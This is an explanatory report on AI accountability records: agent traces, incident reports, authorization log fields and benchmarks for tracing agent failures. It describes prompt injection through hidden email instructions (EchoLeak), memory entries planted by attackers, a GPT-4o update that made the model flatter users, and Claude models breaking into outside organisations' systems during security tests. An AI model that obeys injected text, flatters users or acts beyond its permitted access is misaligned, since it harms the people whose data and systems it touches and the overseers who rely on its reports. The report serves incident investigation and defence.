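# How much AI accountability records should ask for: completeness, adherence and incident investigation

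## What an accountability record is and how it falls short

An accountability record is any record an organisation keeps so that someone can later establish what an AI system did, for whom and with what result. Examples include a log of the emails an automated assistant sent and the form a nurse fills in after a diagnostic program misses a fracture. The reader is often someone who was not involved in the event, such as an auditor, a regulator or an engineer who joined the company a year later.

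Accountability is a loosely defined term. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. They still see broad agreement that one party owes another an account of its conduct. The process has three phases: the first party gives information, the two debate it, and the second party reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. In the literature they survey, the purposes of accountability include control over people who act for others, learning from errors, and redress. A record supplies the information and gives the debate firmer evidence than the memory of the party being questioned.

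### Agents, tools and traces

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools. Its core is a model, today usually a large language model, which takes in and generates text. Ordinary program code around the model, called the scaffolding, gives it instructions and carries out the actions that its output calls for. A tool is anything the agent can operate through that code, such as a browser, an email account or a database. An agent told to find a cheaper supplier and write to them might search the web, query the firm's purchase records, draft a message and send it, with no person involved between the steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and included only systems that work with little oversight, break a broad objective into steps, change things outside themselves and cope with vague instructions.

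When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the question and the answer may be most of the evidence, but an agent's error can start many steps before the harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of agent security incidents should contain, describes such an incident as a trajectory of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. A trace is the automatic, time-ordered record of that trajectory. It contains the agent's inputs, its reasoning text (the working that many models generate before an action), its tool calls and their results. According to the documentation page *Tracing*, tracing is on by default in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but a developer can switch it off.

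Developers and deployers are mainly responsible for these records. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a developer as an organisation that creates AI models or specialised systems, and a deployer as one that puts them to use, internally or in products for customers. A user relies on the system without changing it much. A firm that buys an email agent is a deployer, and its staff are users. When an employee gives the agent a task, they also give it the permissions to carry it out, and the agent may pass both to another agent. This is delegation, and it lengthens the chain of events that a record has to cover.

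### Three kinds of record

Accountability records differ in who makes them and when. Software writes automatic logs, such as an agent's trace or a mail server's delivery log, while the system runs. People write documents about a system or its use, usually before anything has gone wrong. Examples include a developer's model card, which describes a model's purpose, training and limits; an entry in a public register of AI uses; and a scientist's statement that AI helped draft a paper. People write incident reports after a harm or a near miss, usually on a form.

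None of the three can replace the others. A list of an agent's permissions can show what the agent could do, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, but only a record of the run can show what it did. That record covers only what happens inside the system, so if someone loses a job because of a misdirected email, the record won't include the loss. An incident report connects the event with the harm, but its author may be a user or an outside tester who never sees the reasoning text or the system's settings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and deployers add the missing material to such reports or keep it ready for investigators.

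### Completeness, adherence, fill rate and sufficiency

Completeness is how much of an event a record captures when everyone keeps it as designed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a log that has an entry for an agent's database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can see that the call took place but cannot reconstruct it.

Adherence is how often people or software make the record, fill it in truthfully and preserve it as designed. In scientific publishing, adherence to AI disclosure rules appears to be low. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had adopted AI policies, which mostly required authors to disclose AI use. They then searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found disclosures in 76. Some authors had no AI use to disclose, but the use of AI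 writing tools had grown sharply across disciplines, so non-use can hardly explain a disclosure rate of one in a thousand.

A field is one item that a record asks for, and its fill rate is the share of records in which it has real content. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of their 30 agents and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, so the overall rate was 83%. Averages like this hide gaps between fields. The rate was only 44% for the 240 safety fields, 135 of which had no public information. *Completeness of Paper-Based Clinical Records as a Dimension of Clinical Record Quality* reports a wider gap in the paper files of four South African hospitals, with scores of 96.6% for timing and 0.4% for consent. Medical researchers often call this measure completeness. *Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record*, for instance, uses "completeness" for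 the share of patients with some value on file and "correctness" for the share of values that are true.

A record is sufficient if it lets an investigator tell the true cause of an incident from other possible causes. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories explain what happened, but Ezell and colleagues show that they leave at least two possible explanations. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. These faults could require different repairs, and an outsider cannot tell which one Microsoft had to fix.

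### Five ways a record fails an investigator

Zhao works through an invented case that includes most of the problems an investigator can face. A firm uses an agent to summarise files and to email documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before it is sent. Three logs are relevant to whether the firm followed this policy in March: the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues approvals, and the log of the mail gateway that handles all external email.

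Sometimes the agent's log has no entry for an event. The gateway's log contains four such emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has entries for only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The agent's log has a valid digital signature, but the signature covers only the entries in the file. Adding fields would not help either, because a field can describe only an event that has an entry.

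A record may also exist but lack the information needed. For another email, the agent's entry lacks both the reference to an approval and the code that would link it to the other logs, and the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao calls the question undecidable and warns against reporting a breach, because the approval may have taken place and left no surviving trace. Nian and colleagues prove that, for rules a machine can check, if every relevant entry lacks a field that the rule requires, no number of other entries can settle whether the system complied. A blank also doesn't show why the information is missing, so Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they had found no information, "None" where they had confirmed an absence, and "Not applicable" where the field did not fit.

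False or default text is harder to spot than a blank field because it looks like an answer. A pre-set value that nobody changed, or a phrase pasted from last week's form, can still raise the fill rate. In Zhao's case, one email has a confirmation from the chat interface under a user's name, but the approval server has no approval for it. The confirmation shows that an event occurred in the interface, but not what the user understood.

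With agents, the problem extends to reasoning text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests that should have had no internet access. The post attributed the attacks largely to the models' false belief that the targets were part of the exercise, which appeared repeatedly in their reasoning text. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on the models' own statements. When its researchers re-ran parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the network was real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence became unambiguous.

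Logs can be deleted before anyone knows they are needed. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. The European Union's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises a system in small steps may take longer than that. Discovery can also take months. In August 2026, Anthropic found a set of test transcripts that its July search had missed, and they contained evidence of a fourth break-in, from January. That evidence would have been lost if the company had deleted transcripts after six months.

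Even a perfect record is useless to an investigator if another party holds it and will not share it. In Zhao's example, the three logs are held by three teams at one firm. The barriers are higher between firms. Developers hold the fullest logs, and Ezell and colleagues observe that they have poor incentives to share some of what they find there, so public incident databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Developers also have some good reasons to withhold logs, which contain personal data and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who provokes an incident so that the mandatory report will disclose the victim's confidential information. They distinguish the evidence an organisation needs to log from the smaller part it should disclose.

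### The trade-off, and the case for automatic capture

When a record requires more information, people can use it to explain more, but they are less likely to keep it, fill it in honestly and preserve it.

The second half of that sentence is a claim about behaviour, and for AI records it is supported more by expert opinion than by measurement. Pustozerova and colleagues give a long list of elements for agent incidents, but they leave open which should be mandatory and warn that the administrative burden can itself cause failures. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) criticises publishers for treating disclosure of AI use as a simple reporting duty, when authors find it demanding to write and worry about how it will make their work look.

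Length alone does not explain poor adherence, though. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined 65 computer science conferences and found disclosure policies at 35 of them. Most of these policies borrowed closely from those of four large societies, none of which specifies what details a disclosure should contain, so a single sentence might be enough. The count by He and Bu suggests that journal authors skip even records that short. If so, cutting fields will not by itself restore adherence.

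Many engineers and regulators would have software do the recording. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, says that every action needs a record with full provenance, including the reason for it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and full enough to reconstruct an agent's whole chain of decisions. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, though this duty has been postponed to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The delay from recording looks small. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a component that intercepts actions before they happen and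 writes tamper-evident records of them. Software also doesn't get tired, and filling in a fortieth field takes it little more work than filling in the first. On this view, automatic recording removes the trade-off because an organisation can record everything without reducing adherence.

If that claim holds, automatic logs should contain every relevant event, survive until someone needs them and let that person find the cause. Anthropic's case gives mixed early evidence. The company had full transcripts and could hardly have found the break-ins without them. But the earliest of the three break-ins it reported in July dated from April, and it found them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, which prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts but still could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning it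 had found in its models. Automatic logging also does not improve the model cards, register entries and incident reports that people write by hand.

### Records for different purposes

How much to require of a record also depends on its use. A developer debugging an agent wants the full trace of a failed run right away and can often rerun the task if the trace is missing, so a short retention period does little harm.

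Someone who compiles statistics needs only a few fields, but they must be the same for every event, with categories broad enough to cover many cases. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend categories over narrative text in standardised reports, partly because a rare combination of details can identify the organisation involved. But broad categories leave out causal detail. Ezell and colleagues relay an example of two accidents with the same autonomous vehicle and similar harms, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Under broad categories, both may be recorded as collisions with the same technical cause.

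Legal liability raises the questions of who authorised what and whether anyone could have altered the evidence, and a narrow record can be decisive here. In Zhao's case, the firm claims that a person approved every such email in March. One delivered email and a complete approval log with no matching entry are enough to refute that claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim takes far more evidence, because the firm must show that its records cover every email. Neither refuting nor supporting it settles what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

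An investigator needs evidence that distinguishes between possible causes, and nobody can fully know in advance what that evidence will be. For EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues ask for the email that Copilot took in, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text, and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences. Most of this would be no use for counting incidents. It must also still exist when someone notices the harm, whereas a debugging log need not last that long. OpenAI's *Tracing* page describes traces as a way to debug and monitor an agent, and states that tracing is unavailable to organisations with a zero-retention agreement.

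## Which questions an investigation asks and which fields answer them

Investigators of an agent incident often know early what harm the agent did, because a customer has complained or money is missing. They then have to find out why it happened, and there is rarely a single cause. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They adapt a method from aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an organisation's management down to one person's slip.

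A system factor is present before anyone gives the agent a task. It may lie in the training data, the human feedback that shaped the model, the training method, the scaffolding or the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. A fault in any of these can cause a whole class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

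Contextual factors are specific to the situation in which the agent acts. The user's request may be vague or conflict with the system prompt. A tool may be out of service, or may give the agent far more access than the task needs. A web page may contain false information or hidden instructions.

Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handles its task and inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. In their example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation), miss that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or choose a sound plan and then leave out the error handling (execution). The labels describe visible behaviour and don't imply that a model thinks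 as people do.

One incident can involve all three groups. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction on a web page, the page is a contextual factor, the weak filter that let the text through is a system factor, and treating the text as a command is a cognitive error. The cognitive error is closest to the harm, but the best repair may be to an earlier factor. Sometimes even a developer with full access to its own system cannot trace the cause with confidence. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

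### What each kind of information can reveal

Ezell and colleagues link 18 kinds of information to the causes each can help reveal. The table below summarizes these links and shows which information they would include in an incident report and which they would only keep for investigators.

| Information | Causes it can help reveal | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
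| User's request; outside content the agent read | Contextual | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full text |
| System prompt; scaffolding logs | System | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full text and logs |
| Reasoning text; responses and actions; times and identifiers | All three | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full logs |
| System documentation and history of changes | System | Links to public documents | Internal documents and change logs |
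| Model version and settings; access to the system | All three, mainly by re-running the incident | Exact version and non-sensitive settings | Access to the same system in serious cases |
| Tools | Contextual | Identity, version, abilities and access rules | What the agent did with each tool, what came back, and any errors |

The division between the last two columns depends mostly on how sensitive the information is, not on how much it explains. A report built this way identifies the system and its tools, so investigators can group incidents that involve the same version. For cognitive errors, though, the only useful information apart from a re-run is the agent's reasoning text, responses and actions, with their times and identifiers. Much of that is likely to contain private data, so the full record stays with the developer or deployer.

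For a shopping agent, for example, Ezell and colleagues want records of the cart's contents before, during and after the agent's visit, any failed purchase attempts, and how the agent got into the account. They also want a separate log for each component, so that an investigator can see which one introduced a fault. Some facts may still be missing from all of these logs. A full set of screenshots from a browser agent may not show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Developers could ask users to volunteer such details, as many software companies do after a crash.

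Ezell and colleagues based this scheme on reasoning and past examples and did not test it on a set of incidents. An entry in the second column means that the information can help investigators find a cause of that type, but it may not help them distinguish between two causes of the same type.

### What a security investigation adds

Pustozerova and colleagues drew up their list for incidents where somebody attacks an agent. Its 17 elements overlap heavily with the scheme above, since both include messages, reasoning text and tool calls. Most of the elements it adds concern ways an attacker can hide where an attack came from.

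One addition is a record of everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory, which lasts from one task to the next. An attacker can plant an instruction there during one task and have it take effect during a later one. The trace of the later task may contain no sign of the attacker. With a record of the earlier write, an investigator can follow the instruction back to its source.

The list also separates what the design allowed from what happened. It has one entry for the autonomy the agent was permitted and another for the autonomy it exercised at the time of the incident. At the low end of autonomy, an agent writes code that exposes private data, but a person reviews and approves the code. At the high end, the user has authorised the agent to run such code without review. The list makes the same distinction for tools and for the other agents that an agent could call on. Pustozerova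 and colleagues compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use.

For delegation, the list includes the full chain from the person or agent that started the task, and the identity under which the agent acted. An agent may use an employee's own permissions or have a separate account with different ones. The list also includes trust boundaries, which mark where a system should stop trusting what it receives. Whether an event counts as a security incident can depend on these boundaries, because an agent may carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user.

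When several agents work together, the list includes all the messages between them. Each agent may work as intended while their interaction causes harm, and a log of any one agent would then show nothing wrong. A log can also record the wrong level of detail. An entry stating that an agent clicked on a certain region of a web page is accurate, but an investigator needs to know that the region was an "approve" button.

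Pustozerova and colleagues note that the precise goal of incident reporting is undefined, which helps to explain why they leave open which elements should be mandatory. A report might be used to reproduce an incident, identify an attacker or support a court case, and each use could justify a different minimum set of elements. It is also unclear how much activity before and after an incident an organisation needs to log. The 23 experts contributed within their own specialisms and did not necessarily endorse every part of the paper, so the list does not show that they agreed on what every report must contain.

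### Who authorised the action

Traces usually show what an agent did better than they show who allowed it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. The agent's use of tools was clear in 40 documents, and some form of trace or monitoring was clear in 37. The limits of the agent's authority were clear in only 17, and the point at which somebody could stop a consequential action was clear in only 6. These figures cannot show how common such controls are, because one person did most of the document coding and the systems may have controls that their public documents don't mention. They do suggest that developers describe what agents do more fully than what agents are authorized to do.

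Shi and DiFranzo point out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, 2026) describe the same gap in finance, where a log may record "payment executed" without linking it to an approval. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026) warn that such an action can look legitimate because the agent's credentials are valid. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

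Engineers have begun to specify the missing fields. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet, and IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) is a draft on how agents should prove their identity and permissions. It sets seven minimum entries for an audit log:

- the agent's verified identity
- the user or system on whose behalf it acts, if there is one
- the tool or resource
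- the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time and a code that links related records
- any security assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, and its cause

The second and fourth entries provide much of the evidence needed to establish authority. The draft also states that a confirmation on the agent's own screen must be tied to a permission from the server that issues permissions. But Zhao notes that the minimum leaves out the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing whether an approval covered the address the agent used.

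A revised draft of *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes separate records for conversations, actions, delegations and permission changes. A delegation record names who passed on authority, who received it, what it covers and when it expires. A permission-change record gives the old and new permissions, what triggered the change and who was responsible. In one sample record, an agent that could only read a calendar gains permission to edit it after a user approves. By putting these records in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any point in the run.

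Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, asks what a record must contain before it can support a factual finding with legal consequences. The starting point is a bare log that shows each action, its time and whether the system permitted it. Janssen goes through four questions that this log cannot settle:

- Did protected data leave the organisation? The record must also show what category of data the agent sent and whether the destination was external.
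- Could a person have intervened? It must also show who had the authority to stop the action and how long they had to do so.
- Was the delegated authority valid? It must also show what the authority covered, when it began, and whether it had expired or someone had revoked it.
- Did an information barrier hold? Suppose one agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends messages to a trading desk, and both are allowed to. The record must also show whether anything from the documents reached the messages.

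Janssen argues that a record generally needs both labels that place events in the relevant legal category and links between those events. This is a minimum, since labels can be false and links can be missing. Janssen plans to test the idea by giving three expert panels the same cases with different amounts of information, but has not yet reported results.

Even a complete chain of authority does not show what a person meant. Surapani and colleagues explain that a digital signature proves only that the holder of a key approved a task.

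### A test for any field

All these lists name fields that might be useful. In a particular investigation, even an accurate field can help distinguish between two possible causes only if they would leave different values in it.

Zhao gives a short proof of the principle behind this test. Suppose two possible histories would produce exactly the same records, but a claim is true in one and false in the other. Any rule that relies only on the records must give the same verdict in both. Either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of the histories, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Zhao's proof is about claims of compliance with a policy, but the reasoning also works for a claim about a cause, such as "the user typed the wrong address".

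A record is therefore sufficient for a given list of causes if any two of them would produce different values in at least one field. With five causes, there are ten pairs to tell apart. Adding fields helps only if they separate pairs that the existing fields don't, so a record with forty fields can be less useful than one with four. A record that separates all five suspected causes may still miss a sixth that nobody considered.

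A value that is only somewhat more likely under one cause than another is still evidence. Some fields are also useful even though they don't help distinguish between causes. For example, without a time or a linking code, an investigator may not know which entries in two logs refer to the same email.

Which component writes the field also matters. A faulty or compromised component that writes its own log may leave the same entry whatever happened. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log that the agent's own software kept. A cryptographic check on that log caught none of them, but a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

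### An email to the wrong address

In an invented case, an employee at a housing office asks an agent to email a tenant, Anna Berg, a copy of her rent file, which contains her income and bank details. The agent always looks up the tenant in a contacts database and also has a memory of earlier tasks. The file goes to a stranger. A basic log records the time, the agent's name, the tool, the recipient's email address and the status "sent".

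At least five causes fit this log. The employee may have typed the wrong address in the request. The database may have had the wrong address under Anna Berg's name. The agent's memory may have contained a note to use that address for her. The agent may have had the right address but confused her with another person called Berg. Or the agent may have passed the right address to the email tool, where a faulty autocomplete function replaced it.

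Every field in the basic log would have the same value under all five causes, so it separates none of the ten pairs. Four other fields separate them all:

| Cause | Employee's request | Database entry for Anna Berg | Memory note about her | Address the agent gave the email tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's typing error | Wrong address | Right address | None | Wrong address |
| Error in the database | Name only | Wrong address | None | Wrong address |
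| Misleading memory note | Name only | Right address | Wrong address | Wrong address |
| Agent's confusion | Name only | Right address | None | Wrong address |
| Fault in the email tool | Name only | Right address | None | Right address |

An investigator can find the typing error in the request, the bad data in the database entry, and the problem with the memory note in the note itself. The address that the agent gave the email tool is correct only if autocomplete was at fault, so it identifies that case. The agent's confusion has no field of its own, so an investigator has to establish it by finding that everything the agent took in was right and the address it passed on was wrong. The agent's reasoning text might show the confusion directly, for instance by mentioning the other Berg, but such text is not always reliable.

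In the table, the agent's confusion differs from each of the other causes in exactly one field, so if any of the four fields is missing, one of those causes can't be told apart from a mistake by the agent. In a case like this, investigators with an incomplete record will tend to blame the AI. Without the memory record, for example, the housing office might replace the model and leave the misleading note in place.

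Finding the cause at this level may only raise another question. If the problem was a memory note, an investigator will want to know whether an employee dictated it by mistake or an attacker planted it in an email. The wording could be the same in both cases, so the investigator needs the field that records when the agent wrote the note and what it was reading at the time. If the agent confused two people, the error may be new or long-standing. The model version and change history would show whether the system had changed recently, and re-running the request on the older version would test whether the change was responsible.

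Checking whether an email was authorized requires another field. Suppose the office requires a manager to approve any email containing bank details. If the entry reads only "approved", an investigator couldn't tell whether the manager had approved the wrong address or had approved an email to Anna Berg before the address went wrong. Including the recipient in the approval record would distinguish the two cases. To show that the rule applied at all, the log would also need Janssen's label for the category of data in the attachment.

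All four fields in the table contain or concern personal data. Under the scheme of Ezell and colleagues, the incident report would include the model version and a description of the tools, which are the same under all five causes. The full requests and results would stay with the developer or deployer. Redaction can preserve the evidence, though. If the report replaced each address with a consistent label, such as "address 1" and "address 2", a reader could still see where the wrong one first appeared.

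### The missing records of EchoLeak

The public record of EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, has the same weakness as the housing office's basic log. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, explains in one sentence that an attacker could inject commands into Copilot and obtain information over a network. It adds that an attacker could automate the method and that there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Both entries have a dash in place of a version number. One classifies the flaw as injection in general and the other as command injection. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no attacker had reached sensitive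 user data.

An administrator can tell from these fields how urgent the problem was. But the fields would have the same values whether the model failed to recognise that the hidden commands came from an outsider, recognised this and complied anyway, or was given no reasonable way by the scaffolding to distinguish them from legitimate instructions.

The exact text that the model received would help with that third possibility. If the scaffolding had combined the email with the user's request without marking where each came from, the scaffolding would need fixing. If it had clearly marked the email as outside content, the model would be the more likely source of the failure. Ezell and colleagues infer from public information that the scaffolding neither caught the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output, but its design is not public. Logs from Copilot's filters could show whether a filter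 had examined the email and passed it, or whether no filter had examined it.

The model's reasoning text is the record most likely to separate the two explanations that concern the model itself. If the model described the commands as suspicious there before following them, that would count against a failure to recognise them. If it didn't mention them, either explanation could still be true. A stronger check would be to rerun the same input, varying how clearly the email's origin is marked, and see when the model stops complying. This would require access to the same version of Copilot with the same settings, so the dash in the public entries leaves out information an investigator would need.

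A log of permissions might look normal, because Copilot had access to the mailbox. But as Surapani and colleagues put it, permission to read content does not include permission to take instructions from it. To show that Copilot had taken instructions from the mailbox's content, a record would have to link each action to the text that prompted it and state whether that text came from the user or an outsider.

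The last missing record is the history of Microsoft's defences, including the patch. It would show which component the company changed, and so which fault it thought it was repairing. Investigators could then test the patched system with different emails designed to exploit the same fault. Without that history, an outsider has little basis for judging whether the patch removed the cause or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

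## Tests of which fields matter

The lists of fields described so far are based on reasoning and past cases, and experiments can test them. Researchers take failed runs with known causes, hide part of each trace, and count how often a reader, almost always a language model, can still name the component and step that caused the failure. They call this task failure attribution.

Much of this work builds on Who&When (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). This benchmark, a set of test problems with known answers, contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each run, the reader names the responsible agent and the decisive step, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

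The logs in Who&When contain what each agent produced but not what it received. If an agent reports a wrong date, it may have misread a web page or correctly copied the wrong date from another agent's message, and its output would be the same either way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reviewed the 184 runs and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, failed far more often than that, identifying the responsible agent in 51% to 54% of runs and the decisive step in about 13%.

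### Inputs and system information

Chen and colleagues then built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with much fuller traces. The runs come from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under a coordinating agent, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software. A program between the agents and their language model copied every request and response. For each step, the trace records the agent's full input, its output and any tool activity. Each run also comes with information about the whole system, including the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the program code.

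Three people with experience building such systems read the full traces and marked the responsible component and the decisive step, the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, the blame goes to the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until then. An investigator might want to fix both agents, but the benchmark allows only one answer.

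Chen and colleagues hid the inputs, the system information or both, and had GPT-4o read the rest of the trace. It either read everything at once or chose which steps to open and read them one piece at a time.

| What the model could read | Right agent, reading all at once | Right step, reading all at once | Right agent, opening steps | Right step, opening steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
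| No system information | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and tool logs only | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

When the model read everything at once, it found the decisive step in about 62 of the 220 runs with the full trace and in about 35 with only outputs and tool logs. The paper's headline gain of 76% is the relative increase in the step score, from 17% to 30%, when the model opened steps one by one. Missing fields made it harder to find the step, and had less effect on finding the agent. A reader can often guess the agent from how the work was divided, but needs to see what the agent was working from to tell where things went wrong.

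The two groups of fields partly duplicate each other. The all-at-once reader's score on the decisive step fell by 10 points when the inputs were hidden, by 7 when the system information was hidden, and by only 12 when both were hidden. The task instruction, for example, appears in both groups. The inputs helped slightly more, but they take up far more space because every step has its own, while much of the system information stays the same from run to run.

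In these tests the model also knew the correct result of the task, as an investigator often does. Without that result, the step score of the reader that opened steps one by one fell from 30% to 26%. Re-running the system helped a little. When the model could go back to a suspected step, correct the input and watch the next three steps, it found the decisive step in 33% of runs. Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where the model located 8% of errors in the first third of a run and 52% in the last third. By the time an early error has visible effects, many later steps look equally suspicious.

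The experiment is a limited guide to which fields to record, for two reasons. It removes large groups of fields, so it can't show whether the benefit of the inputs comes from the task instruction, the messages from other agents or something else. The model also finds the right step in only 30% of runs when it has all the fields, so it may be failing to use some that a better reader would find decisive.

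### Removing one group of fields at a time

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, August 2026) addresses the first limit by creating failures deliberately. In its simulated workflows, several components work together to update one record, such as a customer's order. At a chosen point, the researchers insert a reference to a different order. The reference is valid, so nothing goes wrong at first. Several steps later, another component looks it up, the update succeeds on the wrong order, and a final check reports the mismatch. The reader has to find the step where the wrong reference was inserted.

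The main set has 96 clean runs and 216 faulty ones. The faulty runs come in pairs, and the two runs in each pair have the same task, symptom and outcome but differ in where the error entered. Zhu and Pu presented each run in several versions with different fields visible, so any change in the score had to come from the record rather than the run.

With the full trace, four of the five models Zhu and Pu tested found the origin in 85% to 97% of faulty runs, and the fifth, Qwen 3.7 Max, found it in 34%. Zhu and Pu also made a version with only the generic fields of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software. From this version the models could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but none of them found the origin in more than 0.5% of cases, and 99% of their answers pointed to the update of the wrong order. A log that is excellent for detecting failures may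 therefore be useless for finding their cause. This result may not apply to every log in this format, because Zhu and Pu included only a conservative set of fields and a developer can record more.

They next sorted the fields into seven groups and removed them selectively, using 144 of the faulty runs.

| What the models could read | Right step, from the weakest to the strongest of five models |
|---|---|
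| All seven groups | 40% to 100% |
| All except decisions (which reference a component chose) | 0% |
| All except provenance (which record each reference stands for, and what the system retrieved) | 9% to 66% |
| All except tool inputs and changes of state | 81% to 100% |
| Only identity, decisions, provenance and the final check | 86% to 100% |
| Only decisions, provenance and the final check | 6% to 62% |
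| Only tool activity, the final check and error status | 0% |

"Decisions" here means the choice itself, not the agent's explanation of it. In the housing office's case, the equivalent would be the address the agent gave the email tool. The score of zero without this group follows from the design, since the two runs in a pair then look identical. By the test of rival causes, a reader could find the origin in both runs of a pair only by luck. A reader who guessed between the two possible origins would still have been right about half the time, but the models scored zero because 98% of their answers named the later step where the wrong reference took effect.

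Four groups of fields did as well as seven, or better, which is the most useful result for deciding how much to record. The weakest model more than doubled its score when it had fewer fields to read. Removing tool inputs and changes of state left four of the five models at least as accurate as before, and Zhu and Pu suggest that extra detail about later events can distract a model from the origin. But recording who acted mattered a great deal once the choices were visible, because a choice is hard to place in the run when the record doesn't show who made it.

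These percentages apply to artificial faults that leave a single clear trail. Zhu and Pu repeated the test with another artificial fault, in which a component accepts conflicting evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol found 23 of 25 origins with the full trace and none without the decisions. The five models also read 218 of the TraceElephant runs, where the failures arose naturally. They found the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of these runs, although Zhu and Pu had shortened long inputs to 3,000 characters. With the content of the fields blanked out, they found none. Content therefore matters in real failures too, but the exact ranking of the seven groups may differ, because the error in the simulated workflows is always a wrong reference, which makes the field containing the reference important.

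A reader should also recognise when the record can't settle the question. Zhu and Pu gave the models pairs of runs that looked identical but had different origins, and told them to say so if the evidence was insufficient. With very few fields visible, no model named an origin. With many fields visible but the crucial ones missing, Claude Opus 5 named an origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives before answering lowered the rates for the first three to 0%, 14% and 39%, and had no effect on the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more often when the evidence was sufficient, from 24% to 34% of such cases. A long record that lacks the decisive field can therefore be more misleading than a short one, because it looks complete.

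### Explanations and the records behind them

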